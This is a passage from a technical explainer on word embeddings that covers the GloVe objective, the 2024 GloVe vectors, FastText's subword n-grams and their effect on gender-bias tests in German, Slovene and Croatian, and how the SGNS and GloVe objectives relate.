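"Water" is a much more common neighbour of "ice" than "solid" is, but it is almost as common near "steam", so it does little to distinguish the two. The ratio brings this out. It is far from 1 for "solid" and "gas", and close to 1 both for a word related to ice and steam alike and for a word related to neither. Pennington and colleagues concluded that vectors should reproduce the ratios, and looked for a function F that computes them:

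F(v_i, v_j, u_k) = P_ik / P_jk

Here v_i and v_j are the word vectors of "ice" and "steam", and u_k is the context vector of the third word. Many functions would do, so they added requirements. They wanted the contrast between two words to appear as the difference between their vectors, which means that F should depend on v_i − v_j. The right-hand side is a single number, so they took the dot product of that difference with u_k:

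F((v_i − v_j) · u_k) = P_ik / P_jk

F now has to turn a difference into a ratio, which is what the exponential function does, since exp(a − b) = exp(a) / exp(b). That gives

v_i · u_k = log P_ik = log X_ik − log X_i

One flaw remains. If "ice" is in the window of "solid", then "solid" is in the window of "ice", so the two roles ought to be interchangeable, but log X_i belongs to the centre word alone. Pennington and colleagues replaced it with a learned number a_i, and added a matching number b_k for the context word:

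v_i · u_k + a_i + b_k = log X_ik

The model is a dot product plus two offsets, a_i and b_k, fitted to the logarithm of a count.

If each a_i equals log X_i, the fitted vectors should have the products in the last column of the table. "Ice" minus "steam" should have a product of 2.2 with the context vector of "solid" and −2.5 with that of "gas". Similarly, "she" minus "he" should have a positive product with the context vector of any word that makes up a larger share of the context of "she" than of "he". Pairs such as "king" and "queen" should differ in a similar way, and the Stanford NLP Group presents such parallel differences as the purpose of the design.

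The requirements are reasonable choices, but different ones would have led to a different model. Pennington and colleagues also derive their objective from skip-gram, by grouping identical word pairs and replacing skip-gram's measure of error with the squared difference between logarithms.

### The weighted objective

No set of 300-number vectors can satisfy the equation for billions of cells at once. GloVe therefore makes the total squared error as small as possible, with a weight f for each cell:

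J = Σ f(X_ij) (v_i · u_j + a_i + b_j − log X_ij)²

f(x) = (x / 100)^(3/4) if x is below 100, and 1 otherwise

A count of 1 gets a weight of 0.03, a count of 10 gets 0.18, and a count of 100 or more gets 1. A pair with a count of 1 must have 5.6 times the error of a pair with a count of 100 to add as much to the total. The lower weight makes sense because small counts are unreliable. One chance sentence can raise a count from 1 to 2, which increases its logarithm by 0.69, whereas going from 100 to 101 increases it by 0.01.

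GloVe gives a word pair with a count of a million no more weight than a pair with a count of 100. This prevents pairs with "the" or "and" from dominating the fit. Word2Vec handles the same problem by subsampling.

Rare pairs still matter a lot collectively because there are so many of them. Pennington and colleagues found that a pair's count in their texts was roughly inversely proportional to the 1.25th power of its frequency rank. If that held exactly, only about 2.5% of the non-zero cells would reach a count of 100, and the cells below that cutoff would account for about four-fifths of the total weight.

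Pennington and colleagues chose the constants by experiment. An exponent of 3/4 worked modestly better than 1, and the exact cutoff made little difference. Word2Vec's noise distribution uses the same exponent, which they found interesting but did not explain.

Training visits the non-zero cells in random order. Suppose "nurse" and "ward" have a count of 50, whose logarithm is 3.9, and the dot product of their vectors plus their offsets is currently 3.0. The error is −0.9 and the weight is 0.59. The program moves each vector a little in the direction of the other and raises both offsets. It uses AdaGrad, which gives every number its own step size and shrinks that step as corrections accumulate. GloVe needs no noise words, because the total can be either too high or too low compared with the logarithm of the count.

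Once the context vectors and offsets are fixed, finding the best vector for a word is an ordinary weighted regression on that word's row of counts. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) uses this to estimate how precisely the counts determine each vector. In vectors from twentieth-century American texts, the position of "she" was much more certain than that of rarer words such as "illumination" and "rigs". The basic formula requires a word to have more distinct context words than its vector has numbers, so it can't be used for some words in a small text.

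### What the offset terms learn

Although nothing in the objective ties the offsets to word frequency, they come to follow it closely. *Linking GloVe with word2vec* (2014) examined this in vectors from 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The correlation between a word's offset and the logarithm of its count rose to about 0.8 during training, according to *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019), which found that the offsets themselves come close to log(N_i / √N). N_i is the total count for word i, and N is the total for all pairs. The logarithm of any co-occurrence count splits into two such terms and the PMI:

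log X_ij = log(N_i / √N) + log(N_j / √N) + PMI(i, j)

If a table of co-occurrence counts totals a million, with 1,000 for "nurse", 2,000 for "ward" and 50 for the pair, the two frequency terms are 0 and 0.7, and the PMI is log 25, or 3.2. They add up to 3.9, the logarithm of 50. If the offsets absorb the frequency terms, the dot product matches the PMI, as *Deconstructing and reconstructing word embedding algorithms* (2019) concludes. The offset of a word like "he" can then absorb most of the effect of its frequency, and the published vectors leave the offsets out. The match is only approximate, because training can set the offsets to other values wherever that reduces the error.

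### Pairs that never occur

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so an empty cell has no target. GloVe therefore sets f(0) to 0 and skips the empty cells, which also avoids most of the computation. Adding 1 to every count before taking logarithms would give these cells a target, but Pennington and colleagues rejected this because an unweighted fit would then give each of the huge number of empty cells as much weight as an informative one.

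As a result, GloVe's objective doesn't push apart two words that never occur together. If a rare first name never appears near "salary", GloVe ignores that fact, whereas Word2Vec sometimes draws "salary" as a noise word for the name and lowers their dot product. Shazeer, Doherty and colleagues (2016) looked for this effect in *Swivel*, using vectors trained on 3.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news. For "bootblack", one of the rarest words in the vocabulary, the nearest words in skip-gram included "shoeshiner", "newsboy" and "bellhop". In GloVe they included "redbull", "240" and "align=middle", a fragment of web-page code. On a test of rare words, the correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.47 for skip-gram and 0.39 for GloVe.

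GloVe did worse than skip-gram on analogies with rare words and better on those with frequent ones. Shazeer and colleagues suspect this is because GloVe has no penalty for placing words that never occur together close to each other. But they were presenting a rival method and did not test GloVe with those zero counts included, so other differences between the methods may contribute.

### Why GloVe adds its two vectors together

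The table of counts is symmetric, so a word's word vector and context vector play equivalent roles and differ only because they start from different random numbers. Pennington and colleagues publish the sum of the two, reasoning that combining two noisy versions of a model tends to cancel some of the noise. They report a small gain in accuracy, mostly on analogies about meaning.

Levy and colleagues showed that the sum also changes what similarity measures. For two words x and y, the product of the summed vectors is

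(v_x + u_x) · (v_y + u_y) = v_x · v_y + u_x · u_y + v_x · u_y + u_x · v_y

The first two products on the right are second-order associations. The last two pair a word vector with a context vector, and training fits them directly to how often x and y occur together. The similarity of "nurse" and "she" in published GloVe vectors therefore directly includes a first-order association, which the similarity of two skip-gram word vectors does not directly include.

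Adding GloVe's context vectors to its word vectors can raise or lower its accuracy. In experiments by Levy and colleagues, it raised GloVe's best accuracy by 3.3 points on the analogy test that Mikolov and colleagues published with Word2Vec, but lowered it by 8.9 points on a Microsoft test of grammatical analogies. Vallebueno and colleagues use the word vectors alone.

### The 2014 results

Pennington and colleagues trained GloVe, skip-gram and CBOW on the same 6 billion tokens, taken from Wikipedia and the news archive Gigaword. All three used 300 numbers per vector, a vocabulary of 400,000 words and a window of ten. The table gives accuracy on the Word2Vec analogy test:

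| Method | Meaning | Grammar | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 63.6% | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Skip-gram | 73.0% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| GloVe | 77.4% | 67.0% | 71.7% |

GloVe reached 75.0% overall when trained on 42 billion tokens of web text. But more text did not always help. Vectors trained on 1.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia did better on questions about meaning than vectors trained on 4.3 billion tokens of Gigaword. Pennington and colleagues attribute this to the test's many questions about cities and countries, which Wikipedia covers thoroughly.

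GloVe's developers acknowledged a weakness in their comparison with Word2Vec. Word2Vec's software was built for a single pass through the text, so they gave it more training by increasing the number of noise words instead of the number of passes, and they left other settings at their defaults. A year later, Levy and colleagues tuned the settings of both methods on one Wikipedia text and found SGNS ahead of GloVe on all eight of their tests. GloVe led by 0.8 points on the Word2Vec analogies only when they used the simpler method of adding and subtracting vectors to answer the questions. The rerun by Shazeer and colleagues produced fairly similar results, with GloVe leading skip-gram by 71.6% to 69.2% on the Word2Vec analogies and trailing on the other seven tests. The evidence supports a GloVe advantage on one well-known test more than a general one.

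### The 2024 vectors

For a decade, most GloVe users downloaded one of the sets of vectors that Stanford had trained on Wikipedia and Gigaword, on web pages or on Twitter. In July 2025 Stanford released new sets, known as the 2024 vectors. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) describe how they made the new vectors, partly because nobody had carefully recorded the exact data and text processing behind the 2014 sets.

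The training method is the same, with a window of ten, a cutoff of 100 and an exponent of 3/4. One set of vectors comes from 11.9 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Gigaword. Wikipedia had roughly doubled in size since 2014, so Carlson and colleagues included Gigaword twice to restore the balance. Gigaword makes up about 74% of the combined text, and its articles date from 1994 to 2010. Most of the text used for these "2024" vectors is therefore older than the original GloVe. The other set comes from 220 billion tokens selected from Dolma, a collection of text for training language models. Nearly a third of that selection is Reddit posts, and most of the rest is web pages. Its newest text is from 2023.

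The Wikipedia and Gigaword vocabulary grew from 400,000 words to 1.29 million and now includes every word that occurs at least 20 times. The additions include "covid", "tiktok", "nonbinary", "transwoman", "latinx" and "bipoc". The 2014 vectors from the same sources lack these words, so a bias test that uses them can't run on those vectors.

Carlson and colleagues compared the sets on analogies, on agreement with human ratings of word similarity, and on recognising names of people, places and organisations in text. These are the results for vectors of 300 numbers:

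| Test | 2014 Wikipedia and Gigaword | 2024 Wikipedia and Gigaword | 2024 Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec analogies | 71.7% | 71.8% | 70.8% |
| Microsoft grammar analogies | 61.4% | 59.4% | 62.3% |
| Similarity, WordSim353 (correlation) | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Similarity, SimLex-999 (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Names in 2023 world news (score out of 100) | 84.5 | 84.9 | 86.2 |
| Names in social media posts (score out of 100) | 36.6 | 37.2 | 39.4 |

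The new vectors are better for recent text and worse at matching human similarity ratings. In the Dolma set, the ten largest disagreements with the SimLex-999 raters were all pairs of opposites, such as "agree" and "argue", that the vectors placed too close together. The evaluation did not test for social bias.

The older vectors are still in use. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses the 2014 Wikipedia and Gigaword vectors alongside Word2Vec and FastText. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) uses the same 2014 set because its experiments shuffle the words of a text, which would change the vectors from a contextual model. The Association for Computational Linguistics gave the original GloVe paper a Test-of-Time award (ACL, 2024).

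## How does FastText build words from pieces, and what does that do to gendered words?

FastText is skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), except that the vector of the centre word is a sum of vectors for pieces of its spelling. Word2Vec and GloVe treat "teacher" and "teachers" as two unrelated symbols and learn each one only from its own occurrences. That works badly for a language like Finnish, where nouns have fifteen cases and many forms rarely appear in a text. *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) lets related forms share piece vectors, so that a rare form benefits from the common ones.

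### The pieces of "where"

The program first marks both ends of a word, which turns "where" into `<where>`. It then takes every run of three to six characters:

| Length | Pieces |
|---|---|
| 3 | `<wh` `whe` `her` `ere` `re>` |
| 4 | `<whe` `wher` `here` `ere>` |
| 5 | `<wher` `where` `here>` |
| 6 | `<where` `where>` |

These 14 runs are the subword n-grams of "where". The complete `<where>` is a fifteenth piece, with its own vector.

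The boundary marks distinguish the word "her" from the letters "her" inside "where". The whole word becomes the piece `<her>`, which does not occur in "where". The two words still share one piece, the unmarked `her`.

The score for a centre word w and a context word c is

s(w, c) = Σ z_g · u_c

where z_g is the vector of piece g, the sum covers all the pieces of w, and u_c is the context vector of c. Training treats this score exactly as SGNS treats the product of a word vector and a context vector. Only centre words have pieces. Each context word still has a single vector.

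A large vocabulary contains a huge number of n-grams. To limit memory use, Bojanowski and colleagues store the n-gram vectors in a table with 2 million rows. A hash function, a formula that turns any string of characters into a row number, assigns each n-gram to a row, so unrelated n-grams sometimes share a vector.

They also draw noise words in proportion to the square root of each word's frequency, whereas Word2Vec uses the 3/4 power. In the Wikipedia text that Valentini and colleagues counted, this makes "he" 1.8 times as common as "she" among the noise words. Subsampling by the published formula produces the same ratio among the real pairs, so "he" doesn't get the slight surplus of pushes that it gets in Word2Vec.

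### What one correction moves

Each correction during training changes every piece of the centre word by the same amount, and so it also changes every other word that contains some of those pieces. How far it spreads depends on the overlap in spelling:

| Words | N-grams in each | N-grams shared |
|---|---|---|
| waiter, waitress | 18, 26 | 6 |
| waitress, hostess | 26, 22 | 3 |
| Lehrer, Lehrerin (male and female teacher) | 18, 26 | 14 |
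| Lehrerin, Jägerin (female teacher, female hunter) | 26, 22 | 6 |
| Lehrer, Jäger (male teacher, male hunter) | 18, 14 | 1 |

Suppose "Lehrerin" appears next to "Schule" (school), and the correction adds a small vector δ to each of its 27 pieces, counting the whole word as one. The vector for "Lehrerin" moves by 27δ. "Lehrer" moves by 14δ and "Jägerin" by 6δ, although neither appears in the sentence. Similarly, a sentence with "Lehrer" moves "Lehrer" by 19δ and "Lehrerin" by 14δ. If the masculine form is much more frequent in the text, it therefore strongly influences the feminine one.

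Shared pieces also enter the similarity of two words directly. Let S be the sum of the pieces that x and y have in common, and a and b the sums of their remaining pieces. Then

v_x · v_y = ‖S‖² + S · (a + b) + a · b

The first term is never negative, so shared spelling tends to make two words similar, although training can offset this through the other terms. In the difference v_x − v_y, the shared pieces cancel and leave a − b, so the contrast between "Lehrer" and "Lehrerin" depends only on the endings and the two whole-word vectors.

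### Better grammar, and vectors for unseen words

Bojanowski and colleagues trained FastText and skip-gram on Wikipedia in several languages and compared their accuracy on analogies:

| Language | Meaning, skip-gram | Meaning, FastText | Grammar, skip-gram | Grammar, FastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 25.7% | 27.5% | 52.8% | 77.8% |
| German | 66.5% | 62.3% | 44.5% | 56.4% |
| Italian | 52.3% | 52.3% | 51.5% | 62.7% |
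| English | 78.5% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 74.9% |

The pieces helped a lot with grammar but hardly at all with meaning. Bojanowski and colleagues used pieces of three to six characters, a range they call arbitrary but reasonable. With six-character pieces alone, German accuracy rose from 62% to 65% on meaning and fell from 56% to 54% on grammar.

The Czech questions come from *New word analogy corpus for exploring embeddings of Czech words* (2016), which includes pairs of masculine and feminine job titles. All the Word2Vec and GloVe models it tested did poorly on those pairs. Bojanowski and colleagues give no separate score for the job-title pairs, so it is unclear whether FastText's large gain in Czech extends to them.

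For a word that never occurred in training, FastText adds up the vectors of its n-grams. An unseen feminine job title would therefore get its vector from the masculine form and from other words with the same ending, without any evidence of how people use the title. This works quite well for general similarity. On one German test, FastText vectors trained on 5% of Wikipedia correlated at 0.66 with human ratings, compared with 0.62 for CBOW vectors trained on all of it.

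The neighbours of rare words show what the pieces contribute. In skip-gram, the nearest words to "english-born" were "most-capped" and "ex-scotland", which evidently come from sports writing. In FastText, the nearest words were "british-born" and "polish-born". Bojanowski and colleagues picked these examples by hand.

### FastText vectors without the pieces

A downloaded FastText file may contain vectors that weren't trained with this method. In *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*, Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017) switched from skip-gram to CBOW and weighted each position in the context window, so that nearby words can count differently from distant ones. They also joined common phrases such as "New York" into single units. With phrases and position weights, accuracy on the Word2Vec analogies rose from 76% to 85% for vectors trained on web pages.

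Their formula for subwords differs as well. It adds the whole-word vector to the average of the n-gram vectors:

v_w + (1/|N|) Σ x_n

N is the set of n-grams in w, and x_n is the vector of one n-gram. The whole-word vector now has as much weight as all the n-gram vectors together. In the 2016 formula, it is one of 27 equally weighted vectors that make up "Lehrerin".

fastText's downloadable vectors differ in how they use subwords. The *English word vectors* page offers four sets, two of them without subword information. The *Wiki word vectors* cover 294 languages and follow the 2016 paper, using skip-gram with default settings. The newer *Word vectors for 157 languages* use CBOW with position weights and only n-grams of five characters. At that length, "waitress" and "hostess" have no n-gram in common, "waiter" and "waitress" share one, and "Lehrer" and "Lehrerin" share three. Each of the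 157 languages comes in two formats, and only the binary one can produce vectors for unseen words.

### Two opposite expectations

Shared pieces could give the male and female forms of a job title similar vectors. "Lehrerin" (female teacher) would then keep most of the meaning of "Lehrer" (male teacher), and an analogy starting from "Lehrer" would lead to "Lehrerin" rather than to a stereotype such as "housewife". Lauscher and Glavaš also suggest that subwords dilute bias.

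But shared endings could also group words by gender. If "Lehrerin", "Jägerin" and "Ärztin" (female doctor) all appear near "sie" (she), their shared ending should take on a feminine association and pass it to every other word with that ending. Bojanowski and colleagues found that endings can strongly affect a word's vector. When they removed one n-gram at a time from "kindness", removing `ness>` changed the vector most.

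The second effect is limited in English, where most job titles have only one form. The `ess>` in "waitress" also ends "business", "process" and "success", so the vector for `ess>` probably reflects those words more than it reflects "hostess". Shared pieces matter more for the words that define gender in a bias test. "Male" shares six of its ten n-grams with "female", and "he" shares `he>` with "she". If this brings male and female words closer together, raw association scores will shrink for every other word, though the WEAT effect size may stay the same.

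### Separating grammar from stereotype

In German, Spanish and Slovene, every noun has a grammatical gender, including nouns for objects. The word for "sun" is masculine in Spanish and feminine in German, and the word for "moon" is the reverse. Researchers who use a bias test built for English can mistake this grammar for a stereotype. *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings* (Puttick, Ikae and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 studies and concluded that translating the English word lists is often not enough.

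Grammatical gender affects word vectors even without subwords. Articles and adjectives change their endings to agree with the noun, so masculine and feminine nouns appear near different word forms. In Italian, "viaggio" (journey, masculine) appears near "lungo" (long), while "gita" (trip, feminine) appears near "lunga". Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, measured this effect in Word2Vec vectors using 529 pairs of inanimate nouns. The average cosine was 0.442 for Italian pairs of the same gender and 0.385 for pairs of different gender. For the English translations of the same pairs, the averages were 0.424 and 0.415, so differences in meaning explain little of the gap. In German, the gap was 0.076, compared with 0.043 in English.

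The effect of grammatical gender is as large as that of familiar stereotypes. In Word2Vec vectors trained on English Wikipedia, "nurse" is at −0.10 and "manager" at 0.06 on the line from "she" to "he". On the equivalent Italian line, "zuppa" (soup, feminine) is at −0.079 and "secolo" (century, masculine) at 0.073.

McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, used WEAT to measure both gender stereotypes and the effect of grammatical gender. They trained ten CBOW embeddings per language on film and television subtitles. With career and family words, the average effect size was 1.6 for English, 1.0 for Dutch, whose grammatical genders do not correspond to masculine and feminine, and 0.85 for German. The German and Spanish results were not statistically significant. They then tested names of objects whose gender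 differs between German and Spanish, such as "sun" and "moon". Masculine nouns lay closer to male words and feminine nouns to female words, with an effect size of 1.9 in both languages. Replacing every word in the training text with its dictionary form (lemma) removed almost all of this association. Each training text had under 3 million words, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger embeddings.

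One way to separate the two is to find a direction for each and subtract. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) does this for Spanish FastText vectors. It takes a gender direction d from pairs such as "he" and "she", and a grammatical direction g that separates masculine from feminine nouns. If both have length 1, the remaining direction is

d_s = d − (d · g) g

The cosine between d and g was 0.389, so the subtraction removes about 15% of the squared length of d. The rest should reflect gender in the words' meaning, if g captures grammatical gender well. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) estimates grammatical directions for contextual models too.

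### Job titles in Slovene and Croatian

The main evidence that FastText is less biased in such languages comes from Ulčar, Supej and colleagues (2021), in *Slovene and Croatian word embeddings in terms of gender occupational analogies*. They collected 234 pairs of Slovene job titles from the national classification of occupations. They kept only single words that appeared often enough in a large collection of Slovene text, and dropped titles with a second meaning, such as "detektivka", which means both a female detective and a detective novel. The Croatian list has 375 pairs and draws partly on the 109 job pairs in *Evaluation of Croatian Word Embeddings* (2017).

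For each male job title, they subtracted a male vector and added a female one, then looked for the nearest word. "Učitelj" (male teacher) should lead to "učiteljica" (female teacher). They also searched from female to male titles, and excluded the starting title in both directions. For the main results, they averaged the male-to-female shift over a dozen Slovene word pairs and accepted answers that differed from the expected word only in case or number. They interpreted more correct answers as less bias.

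The table shows how often the first answer was correct for Slovene. The last column shows how often, across searches in both directions, the starting title itself came first before it was excluded.

| Vectors and provider | Female titles in vocabulary | Male to female | Female to male | Starting title came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText, CLARIN.SI | 93% | 76% | 84% | 32% |
| FastText, Sketch Engine | 79% | 73% | 93% | 10% |
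| FastText, Embeddia | 73% | 69% | 95% | 42% |
| FastText, fastText.cc | 74% | 66% | 61% | 83% |
| FastText, Sketch Engine, lemmas | 86% | 60% | 67% | 80% |
| Word2Vec, Kontekst.io | 67% | 41% | 68% | 48% |

Ulčar and colleagues conclude that FastText had the lowest bias. Word2Vec had by far the worst score from male to female titles, but from female to male it did slightly better than two of the FastText sets. They tested no Word2Vec vectors for Croatian, so the Croatian results can't be used to compare the two methods.

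Missing words explain part of Word2Vec's low score. It had no vector for a third of the female titles, and each missing answer counted as an error. *Primerjava slovenskih besednih vektorskih vložitev z vidika spola na analogijah poklicev* (Supej, Ulčar and colleagues, 2020) reports scores over all 234 pairs. Dividing those scores by the share of female titles in each vocabulary gives about 60% for Word2Vec and between 69% and 94% for the FastText sets. If a correct answer anywhere in the first ten counts, the figures are 88% for Word2Vec and at least 95% for FastText. This correction narrows the gap without closing it, but it is rough, because a synonym or another form of a missing title could also count as correct.

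The embeddings also came from different texts, and there was only one Word2Vec set. Ulčar and colleagues found that the training text mattered more than the number of dimensions. They did not train FastText on the same text with and without n-grams, which would have isolated their effect.

A more basic problem is that spelling can produce the right answer. "Učiteljica" contains 18 of the 22 n-grams in "učitelj", so the two words are likely to be close whether or not the embedding holds a stereotype about teachers. In the fastText.cc vectors, the top result was the starting title itself in 83% of searches across both directions. When the researchers excluded that title, 66% of male-to-female searches gave the correct female form. Ulčar and colleagues observe that the answers from these vectors typically share a root with the starting word. The shared roots fit the expectation that shared n-grams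 pull the two forms together, so the correct answers are weak evidence of less bias.

FastText also gave stereotyped answers when spelling did not lead it to the female form of a job title. None of the Slovene vocabularies contained a female form of "auto mechanic", and the first answer in one FastText set was "seamstress". For "miner", the same set gave "nurse", while Word2Vec's answers included "Barbie", "witch", "prostitute" and "princess". "Homemaker" was among Word2Vec's first ten answers for 38 male titles. The most frequent answer in the CLARIN.SI FastText set was "seamstress", which appeared 15 times. Ulčar and colleagues judged Word2Vec the most biased on this evidence, though they note that a smaller vocabulary also makes the same words come up more often.

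The Croatian results may show the opposite effect, in which endings group words by gender. With the fastText.cc vectors, three of the five most frequent answers in the search for male titles were female. The most frequent was "etičarka" (female ethicist). Ulčar and colleagues suspect it came up because it looks like titles such as "kozmetičarka" (female cosmetician).

Grammar in the surrounding text seems to matter as much as the word pieces. Ulčar and colleagues tested two versions of the Croatian CLARIN.SI vectors, one for ordinary words and one for lemmas. With lemmas, the share of correct first answers fell from 67% to 27% for male to female titles, and from 91% to 24% in the other direction. The starting title came first in 84% of searches, up from 10%. Job titles are spelled much the same in both versions, but lemmas remove the gendered endings of the words around them. This suggests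 that the analogy depends on grammatical agreement to tell male from female titles, so fewer correct answers need not mean more bias.

### German: FastText against GloVe

Prokosch (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about FastText in a bachelor's thesis, *Examining and Mitigating Gender Bias in German Word Embeddings*, which compared published FastText vectors with GloVe vectors, both trained on German Wikipedia. For each pair of job titles, Prokosch calculated how far the masculine form leans towards male words and how far the feminine form leans towards female words, then subtracted one from the other. A pair such as "Jäger" and "Jägerin" (hunter) scores 0 if both forms lean equally far.

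| Job | FastText | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Dancer | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Educator | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Worker | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Doctor | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Over the full list of occupations, the total imbalance was 3.64 for FastText and 1.47 for GloVe. In FastText, the five masculine forms were close to neutral, with associations of 0.04 to 0.12 in absolute value, while the feminine forms ranged from 0.39 to 0.50. In GloVe, the masculine forms ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 and the feminine forms from 0.30 to 0.67.

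This imbalance may not be a stereotype. German uses masculine job titles for mixed groups and for people whose gender is unknown, so "Lehrer" ought to be less male than "Lehrerin" is female. The FastText scores are also similar for all five jobs, which suggests a general difference between masculine and feminine forms more than beliefs about hunters or educators. Shared pieces could add to the imbalance, because sentences about a "Lehrerin" also change the vector for "Lehrer", and the feminine forms share the ending "-in", which the masculine forms lack.

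Prokosch also trained a classifier to recognise the grammatical gender of common nouns from their vectors. It was right 94% of the time with FastText and 90% with GloVe. Prokosch suggests that the n-grams help by capturing suffixes, such as "-chen", which always marks a neuter noun. The two sets of vectors also differ in other ways, so the four-point gap doesn't show that subwords are the cause.

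FastText and GloVe scored almost the same on career and family words, which have no male and female forms to compare. The raw WEAT statistic, not divided by the standard deviation, was 0.43 for FastText (p = 0.06) and 0.40 for GloVe (p = 0.02). FastText's much higher score for job titles therefore probably reflects how it represents masculine and feminine word forms more than a stronger stereotype about work and family.

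## How different are the three training objectives in what they learn?

Researchers often divide embedding methods into predictive ones, which learn by guessing words, and count-based ones, which start from a table of co-occurrence counts. They disagree about where GloVe belongs. *Sparse PPMI Graph Averaging for Random Indexing Embeddings* (2026) calls Word2Vec predictive and GloVe count-based, while Levy and colleagues call both predictive, following the usage of the time. The labels describe how a method computes its embeddings better than they describe what it learns from the text.

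Pennington and colleagues show this by rearranging the skip-gram objective. Skip-gram with the full softmax moves through the text and adds −log Q for every word pair it meets, where Q is the probability it predicted for that pair. If "nurse" and "she" form a pair 60 times, the sum contains the same term 60 times. Collecting the identical terms gives

J = −Σ X_ij log Q_ij

where X_ij is the co-occurrence count. This step leaves the objective unchanged, so a program that had only the table of counts could minimise the same sum without ever reading the text.

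Pennington and colleagues make three changes to get from skip-gram's objective to GloVe's. They drop the softmax denominator and measure the error as a squared difference. They take logarithms, because the counts can be huge. They also replace skip-gram's built-in weight, the total count of the centre word, with the adjustable weight f. They conclude that the two families are "not dramatically different at a fundamental level".

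CBOW does not fit this scheme because its objective depends on whole windows, not only on counts of word pairs. For example, it predicts "nurse" from "she", "works", "as" and "a" together. Levy and colleagues note that CBOW is hard to express as a factorisation of a word-context grid, and *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) finds that it generally has no closed-form target. The derivations below therefore cover SGNS, GloVe and the original skip-gram version of FastText, but not Gensim's default Word2Vec or the FastText vectors for 157 languages, which both use CBOW.

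### The optimum of negative sampling

Early in 2014, Goldberg and Levy wrote that they did not really know why Word2Vec works. Later that year, they proved in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* what Word2Vec's skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS) would learn if its vectors had enough dimensions.

Suppose that "he" is the context word in 10,000 of a text's word pairs and "she" in 3,000. "Nurse" is the centre word in 0.2% of all pairs, so by chance it would appear in 20 pairs with "he" and 6 with "she". It actually appears in 20 with "he" and 60 with "she". The PMI of "nurse" is therefore log(20/20) = 0 with "he" and log(60/6) ≈ 2.30 with "she".

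Let x be the dot product of the word vector of "nurse" and the context vector of "she". Let a be the number of real pairs and b the number of times the program can expect to draw the same pair as noise. If it draws k noise words per real pair, in proportion to their frequency, b is k times the chance count. With k at 5, b is 30 for "she" and 100 for "he". The part of the objective that depends on x is

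a log σ(x) + b log σ(−x)

Its slope is a σ(−x) − b σ(x). The first term is the upward push from real pairs and the second is the downward push from noise. At the maximum the two balance, so σ(x)/σ(−x) = a/b. The left side equals eˣ, which gives

x = log(a/b) = PMI(w, c) − log k

The best product for "nurse" and "she" is log(60/30), or 0.69, and for "nurse" and "he" it is log(20/100), or −1.61. Both are log 5, or 1.61, below the PMI. This shift is the same for every pair, so it cancels in any comparison between "he" and "she".

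The proof has conditions that real training does not meet. It treats each product as free to take any value independently of the others. As *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out, this requires vectors with at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, but their longest vectors had 1,000 numbers. The proof also assumes that noise words are drawn in proportion to their frequency, rather than their frequency raised to the 3/4 power. If a pair never occurs, a is 0 and the best product is minus infinity, so training can only keep lowering the product in ever smaller steps.

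Levy and Goldberg measured how far training falls short of the objective's best possible value. With five noise words, the gap was 36% for vectors of 500 numbers and 7% for vectors of 1,000. However, getting closer to the optimum did not guarantee better vectors. The shifted PMI grid itself, with negative cells set to zero, came within 0.0001% of the optimum but answered at most 47% of grammatical analogies correctly, compared with 63% for SGNS.

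FastText and SGNS have the same best solution for words in the vocabulary, at any vector length, if they draw noise words the same way. FastText represents each of these words with n-gram vectors plus a whole-word vector, which can make up any difference between the sum of the n-gram vectors and the best vector under SGNS. The n-grams do change the path training takes towards that solution, which matters most for rare words because their whole-word vectors receive few updates.

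### How much of the accuracy gap came from settings

If the objectives are so similar, large differences in test results need another explanation. Levy and colleagues tried to explain why Word2Vec had consistently beaten older count-based methods in a 2014 comparison by Baroni and colleagues. They trained 672 sets of vectors on the same Wikipedia text of 1.5 billion tokens, using SGNS, GloVe and two other methods. One used the rows of the PMI grid directly, with negative cells set to zero. The other compressed that grid with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique that minimizes the total squared error.

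The table shows the average correlation with human ratings across six word-similarity tests, using a window of two words on each side. For the plain versions, Levy and colleagues switched off refinements such as subsampling and the smoothed noise distribution. For the tuned versions, they chose the settings on one half of each test and measured the correlation on the other.

| Method | Plain | Tuned |
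|---|---|---|
| PMI grid | 0.553 | 0.611 |
| PMI grid, compressed with SVD | 0.612 | 0.633 |
| SGNS | 0.585 | 0.630 |
| GloVe | 0.532 | 0.573 |

Tuning raised the PMI matrix's score by 0.058, more than the 0.032 gap between the untuned versions of the PMI matrix and SGNS. After tuning, SGNS and the compressed matrix scored practically the same.

Levy and colleagues attribute the earlier result to unequal treatment, because Baroni and colleagues had used Word2Vec with its recommended settings, including the 3/4 power, but had given the count-based methods no equivalent. The PMI formula can easily be adapted by raising the context word's frequency to the power of 3/4. This change lifted the PMI grid's best score on Microsoft's grammatical analogies from 44.3% to 53.5% but didn't affect SGNS's best score. In three of the six similarity tests, tuning also helped more than training on a text seven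 times as large.

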